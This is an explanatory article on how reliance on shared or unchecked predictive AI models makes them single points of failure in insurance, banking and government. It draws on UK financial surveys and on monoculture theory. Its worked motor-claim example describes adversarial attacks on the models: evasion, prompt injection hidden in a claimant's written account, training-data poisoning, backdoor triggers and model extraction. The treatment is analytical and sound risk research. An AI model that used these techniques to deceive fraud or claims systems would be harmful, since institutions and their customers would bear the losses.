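# AI systems as single points of failure: the security risk of relying on algorithmic predictions in insurance, government and business

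## What it means for a prediction to be a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops or corrupts a whole system because nothing independent can replace or correct it. Engineers use the term for sensors, power supplies and bridges. Writers on AI security now also use it for predictive models, which are programs, usually fitted to data, that turn facts about a case into a score, class, forecast or recommendation. Insurers use such models to price risk and pay claims, public agencies use them to look for fraud, and employers use them to screen applicants. If a decision depends on one model, or many institutions use the same one, anyone who deceives or disables that model can affect every decision that depends on it.

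### The engineering definition

The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a military standard for working out how equipment can fail, defines a "single failure point" as the failure of an item that would bring down the system and that neither redundancy nor an alternative operating procedure compensates for. An essential pump therefore does not qualify if it has a working spare or if the crew can do its job by hand. The standard calls the crew's action a "compensating provision". It also defines an "undetectable failure" as one that the operator has no means of noticing, and it requires the contractor to write down what counts as a failure of each item, with allowable limits.

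Applying this to a prediction extends the standard, which expressly excludes software. The fit is imperfect in at least two ways. A broken model can keep returning numbers in the usual format, whereas a broken pump usually stops. The standard also ranks failures partly by how often they occur, which makes sense for wear and bad welds but much less for attacks, because an attacker chooses the failure and repeats it for as long as it is profitable.

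NASA requires its space systems to tolerate at least one failure without catastrophe, through similar redundancy (two copies of a part) or dissimilar redundancy (two parts of different design). It makes exceptions for hazards such as the bursting of a pressure vessel, where failure tolerance is not the right approach, so a single point of failure is not automatically a design mistake. Redundancy can also leave a single point of failure in place. Lecture slides from NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025) describe an oven with two control computers that read the same thermal sensor, so a bad reading misleads both.

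By analogy, a prediction is a single point of failure when an action follows from it and nobody with separate information can overrule or replace it in time. A second model that uses the same data is often no better than the oven's second computer. Suppose that each of two models accepts 5% of forged photographs. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of the forgeries get past both. If they are wrong about the same forgeries, 5% get past both, as many as would get past one model alone. Two models have correlated error when they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

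Models can fail in two ways that need different remedies. In an integrity failure the system keeps running but gives wrong answers, while in an availability failure it gives none, because of an outage, an attack or the supplier withdrawing the service. Staff tend to notice an availability failure quickly, and can get through it if they have a fallback, meaning a tested way to go on deciding without the model. An integrity failure may be undetectable in the military sense, meaning that operators have no way of being alerted to it. A standby server running an identical copy of the model protects against some outages but not against wrong answers.

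### One motor claim, step by step

In an invented example, a driver reports to her insurer that someone scraped her parked car, and submits a short written account and six photographs. An image model identifies the damaged panels and estimates the repair at £2,400. A fraud model uses that estimate, her policy history, her written account and a record from an outside claims database to produce a fraud score of 12 out of 100. The insurer automatically pays any claim under £3,000 with a score below 30, so it pays hers the same afternoon without any employee opening the file. A human adjuster handles all other claims. The decision system is the whole chain from the photographs to the payment, including the adjuster.

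A prediction's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can influence it. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) lists the parties involved in a typical AI deployment: the model provider, the sources of training data, the customers who use the model, the external data users feed to it, and the external systems it consults. Misbehaviour by any of them can make the whole system misbehave. Rescorla is writing about AI in general, but the list fits the claim fairly well.

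| Stage of the claim | Who can reach it from outside | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs and written account | The claimant, who supplies both | Edited, staged or reused pictures; text that misleads the fraud model |
| Damage estimate | The model's supplier; anyone who contributed training pictures | Estimates that run too high, for everyone or only for some cars |
| Fraud score | The outside database; past claimants whose files the insurer uses for retraining | A false history; a model that has learned to trust the wrong pattern |
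| Payment rule | Anyone who submits claims and watches the results | Claims sized to stay just under £3,000 |
| Connection to the model | The supplier, its cloud host, or an attacker who floods the service | No estimates, and a growing queue of unpaid claims |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for the standard names of these attacks. Evasion means changing the input to a trained model so that it gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, a claimant might alter a photograph until the damage estimate rises. If the fraud model is a language model, the claimant can also hide instructions to it in the written account, a form of evasion called prompt injection.

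Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, describes it as manipulation that makes standard learning procedures serve the attacker's objective. The training code can therefore be correct, and inspecting it would not reveal the attack. In the motor example, a fraud ring might file small, plausible claims through one garage for a year. The insurer pays them, records them as genuine and trains its next model on the records. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular sticker on the windscreen. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (2021) sorts these attacks by timing. Poisoning happens during training and evasion happens afterwards, while a backdoor attack spans both stages because the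 attacker plants the behaviour first and supplies the trigger later. The same paper describes an attack on availability that uses inputs crafted to make a model take much longer over each answer, without a flood of traffic.

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model by querying it and learning from its outputs. The copy matters here mostly because a fraudster can privately test a thousand versions of a photograph on it and submit only the one that works.

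In this design the adjuster sees only the claims that the rule sends over, so the adjuster is not an independent check on the score. A forgery that scores 12 never reaches the adjuster, however good the adjuster is. A random audit of paid claims would be independent of the score. If the insurer audits one automatic payment in 50, a gang that submits 35 forged claims has roughly an even chance (0.98 to the power of 35, or 49%) that none is sampled, and at £2,400 each it has collected £84,000. The audit also comes after the payment, and the auditor still has to recognise the forgery.

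### The unchecked model and the shared model

People use "single point of failure" for two situations that call for different evidence. One is the unchecked model, where a single institution acts on a model's output with no independent check on it. The other is the shared model, where many institutions rely on the same model or supplier. This is also called a monoculture, by analogy with farming.

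Unchecked predictions and shared models can occur separately. The hypothetical insurer might have built its models in-house from its own claims. A forgery that gets past them would then cost that insurer money but do little damage elsewhere. Or twenty insurers might license the same image model, but each send inspectors to look at a random sample of cars before paying. A forgery technique that gets past the model at one insurer would then do so at all twenty, but each would have its own chance of catching it. The risk is greatest when insurers share a model and none of them checks its predictions.

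The difference also determines who can address the problem. An insurer can add an audit on its own, but it cannot see what its competitors have bought. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on AI and the UK's operational resilience rules, argues that concentration turns individually reasonable choices into a collective vulnerability, and that no single firm can fully observe how correlated its sector has become. This is a case of systemic risk, which arises when the parts of a system are connected so that trouble in one spreads to many.

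Contracts may not show that two organizations depend on the same model. Two insurers may buy from rival vendors whose products both run on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt into many products. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) calls such a model a single point of failure for the applications adapted from it, because poisoned training data might affect them all and an input that fools the base model could more easily fool those applications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that even models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities if they have come to process information in similar ways. The extent of that similarity has to be measured. A shared service can also fail more simply, by becoming unavailable. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024)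 gives the example of an attacker who overwhelms a widely used AI service and so disrupts the public infrastructure that relies on it.

### Where the idea came from

The argument about shared weakness is older than the current models. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which by one count it cites made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper argued that an attack threatens society as a whole only if the target is "unique and indispensable", such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or if the attack spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread this way because nearly all the machines they reached had the same flaws. Ordinary redundancy, in the paper's account, protects against random faults, but adding computers with the same vulnerability does not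 help if an attack can reach them all. The paper recommended diversity instead, and proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

A trade association of Microsoft's competitors published the report, which is a reason for caution about its passages on Microsoft's conduct. The reasoning about identical machines does not depend on those passages. The security firm @stake, whose major clients included Microsoft, fired Geer after the report appeared, according to CRN's *Security Guru*.

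The parallel with predictive models holds only in part. A worm copies itself, but a forged photograph reaches another insurer only if somebody submits it again. Slammer also spread because many owners had not installed a patch that had been available for six months, whereas a supplier that hosts a model centrally can repair or break it for every customer at once. Such a model is hard to replace and exposes all its users to the same flaw, which combines two cases that Geer and colleagues kept separate. They thought targets of the first kind, the unique ones, were easier to defend because a society can identify them and concentrate its effort there.

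A prediction can also fail because of the data behind it. RAND's *The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work* (2017), a web page from the US policy research organisation, presents a TEDx talk by one of its engineers, Osonde Osoba. He said that AI can easily reflect human shortcomings, including bias and unfairness, in the data used for its decisions. Such data misleads a system even without an adversary. An attacker who can plant false data exploits the same dependence, and needs only some control over the system's inputs rather than a conventional software flaw.

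### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case that predictions have become dangerous single points of failure rests on four claims:

1. Institutions depend on the outputs of predictive models.
2. Outsiders can attack those models.
3. Many institutions share the same weakness.
4. Nobody catches the resulting errors before they do harm.

Surveys of AI adoption are limited evidence of dependence, because a firm that reports "using AI" may use it to draft letters or to pay claims. Better evidence would be the share of decisions that go through with no human involvement, how often reviewers overrule the model, and whether the institution has ever tried to work for a day without it.

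Experiments can show that outsiders could attack the models. The strength of that evidence depends on what the experimenters allowed the attacker to know and change, how many attempts the attack took, and whether the altered input would still work after an ordinary upload. Recorded attacks on systems in use are better evidence that somebody finds the effort worthwhile, but they undercount the real number because a successful evasion looks like a correctly paid claim. A small number of recorded attacks could therefore mean either that the systems are safe or that nobody noticed the attacks.

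Suppliers' market shares can overstate or understate how much organisations share a weakness. Two insurers that use the same model may set different thresholds and send different cases to staff, while two with different suppliers may depend on the same foundation model. Researchers can measure shared weakness more directly by counting how often two models are wrong on the same cases, or by testing for transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

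Testing the claim about late detection requires case histories that show how long the wrong decisions went on, who noticed them, and whether anyone could reverse them. Some losses are permanent, such as the months a patient loses to a wrongly refused treatment, whereas an insurer can try to recover a payment. Failures without an attacker are useful evidence because accidental errors have to get past the same reviewers and audits as planted ones. Evidence can also come from trials in which experimenters give human reviewers wrong predictions and count how many they correct.

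Some versions of the worry don't need all four claims. An unchecked model can be a single point of failure without sharing a weakness with other models, and an outage can occur without an attacker. But the claims a version needs must all be true of the same institutions at the same time. A survey of banks' credit models and a laboratory attack on an image classifier do not together establish a single point of failure in either system. Evidence that the necessary claims hold together has been scarce. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

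## How far insurers, banks and governments depend on shared models

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. Most responding firms now use AI, and a growing share of it comes from outside suppliers. Firms report very few systems that act without human involvement. The surveys give much less information about whether a firm could carry on without its models, which is the test of a single point of failure.

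### Advice, reversible decisions and automatic decisions

An institution can treat a model's output as advice, as a decision that staff can overrule, or as a decision that no employee reviews, and it depends on the model more at each step. A lender uses a credit score as advice if an employee reads it along with the applicant's bank statements and then makes up her own mind. At the second step, the system declines applicants automatically, but a manager reviews the refusals each evening and can reverse them. At the third, refusals go out without any employee seeing them. The boundaries blur in practice, because an employee who follows the score 99 times in 100 adds little to it.

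The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covers 118 firms, gives figures that roughly match these degrees. Firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. They classed 24% of those, or about 13% of all uses, as semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions itself but should involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

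The 2% figure may understate the share of decisions that models make alone. The motor insurer in the earlier example would probably call its claims system semi-autonomous, although the model alone decides every claim that the adjuster never sees. If nine in ten claims were small and unsuspicious, the insurer could truthfully use that label while people looked at only a tenth of the system's decisions. The survey also counts uses rather than decisions, and one use might produce a dozen decisions a year or a million.

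The 2026 survey asked about AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. Most of these agents recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. Only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even including planned deployments. The 2% from 2024 was a share of uses rather than firms, so the matching figures do not show that autonomy stayed the same. A model that scores claims and triggers payments under a fixed rule might not count as an agent.

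### The British surveys of 2024 and 2026

The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings draw on the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, so small changes between the two surveys mean little. The table combines the Bank's 2024 results with figures from Lewis Silkin, Legal 500 and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

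| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 118 | 196, of which 105 in full |
| Respondents using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Reported AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Systems rated high materiality | 16% | about 7% |
| Systems in operations and IT | about 22% | about 31% |
| Top three cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |
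| Top three model providers' share | 44% | 54% |

Outside suppliers now provide more than half of the systems that firms rate as highly material, up from about a third. This is the largest change relevant to shared models. Firms make the rating themselves, using measures such as the number of customers a model affects and its importance to business decisions. Outside suppliers' share of all uses has risen more steadily and over a longer period, from 17% in 2022.

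High-materiality systems have become a smaller share of the total, although Wraight notes that their number rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, probably explains much of the growth. It made up 56% of reported systems in 2026, while foundation models, a closely related category, made up 17% of uses in 2024. Firms seem to have added many tools of modest importance and a smaller number of the systems that matter most to them.

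A few firms account for much of the reported AI use. The ten respondents with the most AI had 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of respondents reported ten systems or fewer. The top ten also had 62% of the high-materiality systems, according to Lewis Silkin. If two or three of those firms switched from in-house models to a supplier's, they could noticeably change the survey's overall percentage.

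The kind of model a firm uses also matters. In the Bank of England's 2024 results, gradient boosting was by far the most common type, at 32% of uses. It adds the outputs of many small decision trees and suits tables of figures such as loan or claims histories. Transformers, the design behind large language models, made up 10%. Two insurers can each train a gradient boosting model on their own claims and share only the method. Firms rated only 12% of their foundation-model uses as highly material, or about 2% of all AI uses that year. The concentration of foundation-model suppliers was therefore fairly weak evidence, in 2024, about the models that priced policies or scored borrowers. It may be stronger evidence now, because generative AI has spread quickly.

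Some business areas already relied heavily on suppliers in 2024, when third parties provided 65% of AI uses in human resources and 64% in risk and compliance. This reliance is more worrying in risk and compliance, because that was also one of the areas where highly material uses were most common.

Firms know less about the systems they buy than the ones they build. In 2026, 77% of respondents reported deep technical understanding of their internally developed systems, compared with 24% for third-party systems. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts for highly material third-party systems. An insurer can get compensation for a bad prediction through a contract, but the contract doesn't help it notice that the prediction was bad.

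### Measuring concentration among suppliers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If three suppliers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten suppliers of equal size. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. In a large market where every institution has one supplier, the index is also the probability that two institutions chosen at random share a supplier. A fraudster who had found a way past one insurer's model would then have a 38% chance of meeting the same supplier's model at another randomly chosen insurer.

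The combined share of the top three suppliers only narrows the index to a range. For cloud providers in 2026, a 79% share is compatible with an index from about 0.21, if the three are the same size and all their competitors are tiny, to about 0.62, if one company holds nearly all of that share. For model providers, a 54% share gives a range of roughly 0.10 to 0.29, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the 44% share in 2024. The two ranges for model providers overlap, so their index might not have risen even though the top three's share did.

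The shares also don't measure how heavily firms depend on each provider. In 2024 the Bank of England asked each firm to list its top three providers of cloud services, models and data, and calculated each provider's share of all the names. The 2026 figures are shares of reported provider relationships, and the figure for models covers companies that supply models through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends queries. A supplier of an office chatbot and a supplier whose model approves every mortgage can each count as one relationship.

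Counting supplier relationships can also hide dependence on a single company. If twenty banks each name one model supplier that they all share and two small ones that no other bank uses, the top three suppliers have 22 of the 60 mentions, or 37%. The market looks fairly diverse by this measure, even though every bank uses the same company. Whether this is dangerous depends on what each bank uses that company for and whether its other suppliers could take over.

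In the British figures, the top three model providers' share of mentions rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024. A change of wording would probably not produce such a large increase. The top three data providers' share also rose, from 25% to 33%, which matters because unrelated models can still use the same bad data. Cloud concentration was already high in 2022 and fell slightly by 2024.

The index will also be too low if rival vendors build on the same foundation model. Suppose the two smaller suppliers do this in the example with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. There are then two underlying models, each with half the market, and the index is 0.5 rather than 0.38. If the largest supplier also uses that model, the index is 1, although customers still see three competing brands.

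Firms have told the regulators that they have trouble seeing this far into their AI supply chains. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records a February meeting of a forum run by the Bank and the FCA, where a working group discussed how to make these supply chains more transparent. Members also said that vendors sometimes change their models at short notice and that customers have limited control over this. They saw this as a possible source of correlated risk, since one update can alter decisions at many firms at once. Some thought that failures could coincide even where the underlying models differ, because of speed, autonomy and other shared dependencies. The minutes record the judgements of informed participants but give no measurements.

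### Insurers and public agencies

In the 2024 survey, insurance had the highest share of firms that reported already using AI, at 95%. That was 18 of 19 firms, so one different answer would have changed the figure by about five percentage points. The category included general, health and life insurers as well as companies that provide services to them.

General insurance accounted for 10% of all AI uses reported in the survey and was one of the areas where highly material uses were most common. This is reasonable evidence that British insurers use models for things they consider important. The figures do not separate claims from pricing and underwriting. That distinction matters for security because a claimant can submit new photographs with every claim, while a person buying a policy may have little influence over most of the facts that set the price. The figures also do not show how many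 insurers share a pricing or claims model.

For public agencies, the equivalent sources are official lists of tools, such as the US federal inventory of AI uses and the UK register of algorithmic tools. Counting entries has the same weakness as counting uses at a bank, because a model that screens every benefit claimant for fraud counts the same as a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. The count also does not show which supplier's model each tool runs on.

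The FCA, a public agency, is itself starting to rely on AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is building tools to oversee 60,000 firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028. It is also developing an AI agent to help supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. With that many firms, a supervisor has a reason to let software choose which ones to examine. Whether the software becomes a single point of failure depends mostly on whether staff also examine some of the firms it has not flagged.

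### What a survey can miss

The first problem with the surveys is that their results depend on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% in the economy as a whole, alongside the figure of around 75% from the Bank and the FCA. The two surveys need not contradict each other, because they cover different populations. The 21% includes real estate, and larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Firms with little AI may also have had less reason to take part in the 2026 survey, which was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes.

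Surveys from other countries are hard to compare with the British ones for similar reasons. Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned 20 large financial institutions and 78 affiliated licensed firms in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, reports that 30% of the institutions had adopted AI agents and another 25% were running pilots. The British figure for deployed agents is 80%. Hong Kong's large institutions may really be that far behind, but differences in sample and in what respondents count as an agent could explain much of the gap. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that two Canadian regulators put AI adoption among financial institutions at roughly 30% in 2019 and 50% in 2023, and projected 70% by 2026. Because the 70% is a projection, it isn't comparable with the 86% that British firms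 reported.

Firms also report their own AI use, and they don't all count it the same way. The June 2026 minutes of the AI Consortium, the Bank and FCA forum, record a member saying that firms define an AI use case inconsistently. One bank might list a fraud system as a single use case, while another lists each of the five models in a similar system. A firm may also leave out AI that it doesn't know a vendor has built into its ordinary software. Respondents to the 2024 survey named such hidden models among the risks they expected to grow most over the following three years.

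The most important distinction is between using a model and being unable to make decisions without it. Two banks might both rate the same system as highly material, even though one could cope for a day with simple rules and the other has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work.

In the 2026 survey, firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, and Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested their exit plans. This is evidence of dependence, because a firm that has not tested its exit plan does not know whether it can leave its supplier. The evidence is limited, however, because exit plans usually cover an orderly move to another supplier over weeks or months. They may not cover what a claims department should do if its damage estimates suddenly stop arriving, and they offer no protection while the estimates are wrong and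 nobody has noticed.

The survey found that human approval and checks before deployment were widespread, but continuing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. Checks before deployment can catch a model that is bad from the start, but not a forgery technique invented a year later.

### Warnings about dependence

Politicians, rating agencies and regulators issued warnings about AI in finance during 2026. These warnings are useful as informed opinion, but several repeat the same statistics, and some concern a danger that has little to do with relying on predictions.

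In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for what it called a "wait-and-see approach". Computer Weekly's *UK financial regulators exposing public to ‘potential serious harm’* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was not confident that the financial system could handle a major AI-related incident. The committee asked for AI-specific stress tests. It also asked the government to bring AI and cloud companies into a regime for suppliers critical to the financial system. That regime covered no companies at the time.

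The Treasury later designated four units of large cloud providers under that regime: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Some of these also supply AI models, but none mainly develops them. The committee's figure for AI use, 75% of firms, matches the 2024 survey and is probably the same measurement, so it should not be counted twice.

An IT professional at a UK bank told Computer Weekly anonymously that all the banks use the same two or three cloud services and a handful of AI providers. The cloud figures make this plausible but cannot confirm it, because they measure only shares of relationships. He concluded that the entire financial system depends on those suppliers. The evidence does not establish this, since a bank may use a supplier for work it could postpone or do by hand.

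The credit rating agency Moody's made a more careful version of the argument in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. It warned of "systemic dependency", in which many banks and insurers could come to rely on the same foundation models and cloud infrastructure, so that an outage at one provider would spread quickly across customers and sectors. It also warned of "vendor dependence", in which a few dominant suppliers gain power over prices. Moody's said financial firms have some protection because they have experience negotiating technology contracts, can use open-source models or several providers, and keep control of their own data. Its warning was mainly about outages and bargaining power rather than integrity failures.

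Regulators were paying even closer attention by October. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), based on six unnamed sources, reports that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. They asked, among other things, whether banks use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Dependence on outside technology providers was one of the concerns, but much of the report is about cyberattacks and agents that escape control.

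Much official concern in 2026 was about attackers using AI. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warned that the most capable models help attackers find weaknesses and break in faster. The Bank of England made a similar argument the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). In November the UK regulators consulted on guidance for firms facing such attacks. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes attackers using AI to turn a newly published software patch into a working exploit within hours.

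AI-assisted hacking is a different risk from the one examined here. A bank that made no predictions with AI would still be a target for hackers who use it. A forger who fools a bank's fraud model exploits the bank's reliance on that model, and may need neither AI nor a break-in. The two risks overlap if an intruder in the bank's network alters a model or its training data. But a warning that AI is making hackers faster is not evidence that banks rely too much on their models.

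Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, wrote to G20 finance ministers on 28 August 2026 about the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk. He also raised the risk of concentrated investment in AI companies, which could lead to losses if their valuations fell. That risk is easily confused with dependence on shared models, but an insurer could own no AI shares and still depend on one claims model. Part of the letter does apply to shared models. Randall reports that the FSB wants stronger arrangements for recovery when disruption hits many institutions at once, which would be useful whether the cause was a hacker or a failed supplier.

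## What theory says about many institutions using one model

Economists and computer scientists use mathematical models to study how much risk institutions add by relying on the same supplier. A survey can show that twenty insurers share a supplier, but not how much this increases their risk. The simplest model shows what happens when institutions that might have failed separately fail together.

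### Average failures and simultaneous failures

Suppose that n institutions each have a probability p of failing in a given year. A failure might be a forgery technique that gets past an insurer's fraud model for months. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two institutions, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The expected share of institutions that fail is p, whatever the value of r. The variance of that share, which measures how much it swings from year to year, is

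p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Each of the n institutions adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds r times as much, because its members tend to fail in the same years. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the share of institutions that fail. The table shows the results for 20 institutions with p = 0.05. Its last column gives the number of independent institutions for which this share would have the same variance.

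| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the share that fails | Equivalent number of independent institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9 percentage points | 20 |
| 0.2 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 21.8 | 1 |

On average, one institution fails per year in every row. If failures are independent, five or more institutions fail in the same year only about once in 400 years, and all 20 failing in one year is practically impossible. If r is 1, no institution fails in 19 years out of 20, and all 20 fail in the remaining year. Geer and colleagues were in effect warning about the bottom row when they objected to running everything on one operating system.

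A shared model can go longer without a failure than a group of separate models, even if each model is equally risky. If every model has a 5% chance of failing each year, 20 institutions with independent models are very unlikely to get through ten years without a failure, but 20 institutions sharing one model have a 60% chance of doing so. Ten years without a failure is therefore weak evidence that a supplier's shared model is safe.

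The larger swings matter only if damage grows faster than the number of failures. This seems likely in insurance, where healthy companies could lend adjusters to one competitor in trouble but not to nineteen. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, expected damage is about 2 units a year when companies fail independently and 20 when they share a model.

Even an accurate value of r does not determine how likely the worst case is. If 20 institutions either all fail or all survive in one year out of five, and fail independently in the other years, then r is 0.2 and all 20 fail together about once in 100 years. If their common level of risk instead varies from year to year according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain probabilities, then with the same p and r all 20 fail together about once in 90,000 years. Measuring how often pairs of institutions fail together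 cannot distinguish these two cases.

### An attacker's costs and returns

The formula treats p as fixed, which suits accidents better than attacks. Attackers prefer more valuable targets, and a model is more valuable to attack when many institutions use it, so sharing a model can raise the probability that it fails.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker spends £1,000,000 to find a way past one model and can then take £100,000 from each institution that uses it. If 20 institutions each use a different model, every attack loses £900,000, so an attacker who wants money has no reason to attack any of them. If all 20 share a model, the attacker makes a profit of £1,000,000, and the attack would break even with only ten institutions sharing it.

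The institutions can respond by sharing the cost of defence. If they pay the supplier to harden the shared model until an attack costs more than £2,000,000, the attack is no longer profitable, and each institution pays only a twentieth of the bill. Quick repair also helps, because the attacker makes a loss if the supplier fixes the model before the tenth institution has paid out.

Whether anyone will pay for this defence is less certain. Most losses fall on customers, so the supplier has little reason to spend heavily unless contracts make it liable, and each customer may hope the others will press for the improvement. Pooled defence is also less effective against a hostile government that wants to disrupt payments and does not need to make a profit.

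Separate models deter a profit-seeking attacker only if getting past a model costs between £100,000 and £2,000,000. Below that range, every institution is worth attacking on its own, and above it, even the shared model is not worth attacking for profit. If attacks become cheaper, diversity can therefore stop working as a deterrent, although the attacker still has to repeat the work for each model.

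For separate models to deter an attacker, they must also have different weaknesses. Suppose a method developed against one of the 20 models transfers to each of the others with probability t. The attacker's expected return is then £100,000 × (1 + 19t), which exceeds the cost once t is above 9/19, or about 47%. At that threshold, the 20 models would be as attractive a target as ten identical ones.

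An institution may have a selfish reason to use a different model from the others. If 19 insurers share a model and one uses its own, an attacker still profits from the 19, but the other insurer escapes unless the attack also works on its model. This protection could be worth having even if the insurer's own model is slightly less accurate in ordinary use.

### Why firms may choose a shared ranking that harms them

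In the discussion so far, shared and separate models have produced decisions of the same average quality, apart from attacks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a model can lower that average when institutions compete, even without an attack or shock.

In the main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm can see the candidates' true values. Each firm can rank them with its own private method or with an algorithm available to both. The private rankings are equally accurate and independent of each other. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. Chance decides which firm hires first, and each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

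In an invented example that follows these rules, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 if it is private and by 0.46 if it is shared. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time.

| Rankings the firms use | Expected value of a firm's hire |
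| --- | --- |
| Both private | 62.1 for each |
| One shared, one private | 63.8 with the shared ranking, 61.4 with the private one |
| Both shared | 61.8 for each |

A firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does. It gets 63.8 rather than 62.1 if the rival uses a private ranking, and 61.8 rather than 61.4 if the rival also uses the shared one. But when both firms use the shared ranking, each gets 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would get if both used private rankings.

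The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the weakest candidate second, that firm hires her after the top-ranked candidate has gone. With its own separate ranking, the firm would have had an independent chance of ordering the remaining candidates correctly.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof uses two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's top choice is better on average than its second choice. This makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm that hires second. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

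The proof starts with a shared ranking that is exactly as accurate as the private ones. A firm whose rival uses the shared ranking would then prefer to keep its own. As the shared ranking gradually improves, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either. But a firm that keeps its private ranking while its rival uses the more accurate shared one does worse than if both used private rankings. At that point, both firms would therefore be better off with private rankings than with the shared one. If the shared ranking then improves slightly, it becomes each firm's best choice, but the combined result is still worse than with two private rankings.

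The harm from sharing a ranking can be very small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it. In another, with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4%. They also show that the harm can be severe when a bad hire costs more than he or she produces, because sharing can then turn an overall gain into a loss.

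The result also depends on the shared ranking being only moderately better, since both firms gain from using one that is much better. Sharing a ranking has no effect beyond that of the ranking's accuracy under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of ranking in which each place goes to a remaining candidate with a probability that depends on the candidate's value. In one case with 15 candidates and a different pattern of errors, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

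### Large markets

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with many firms and many applicants. It compares monoculture with polyculture, in which firms use different models. Each applicant has one true value, and each firm sees that value plus a random error. The error is the same for every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture.

All firms have the same number of jobs, and there are fewer jobs in total than applicants. Each firm makes an offer to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that fills every job. This produces a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they got.

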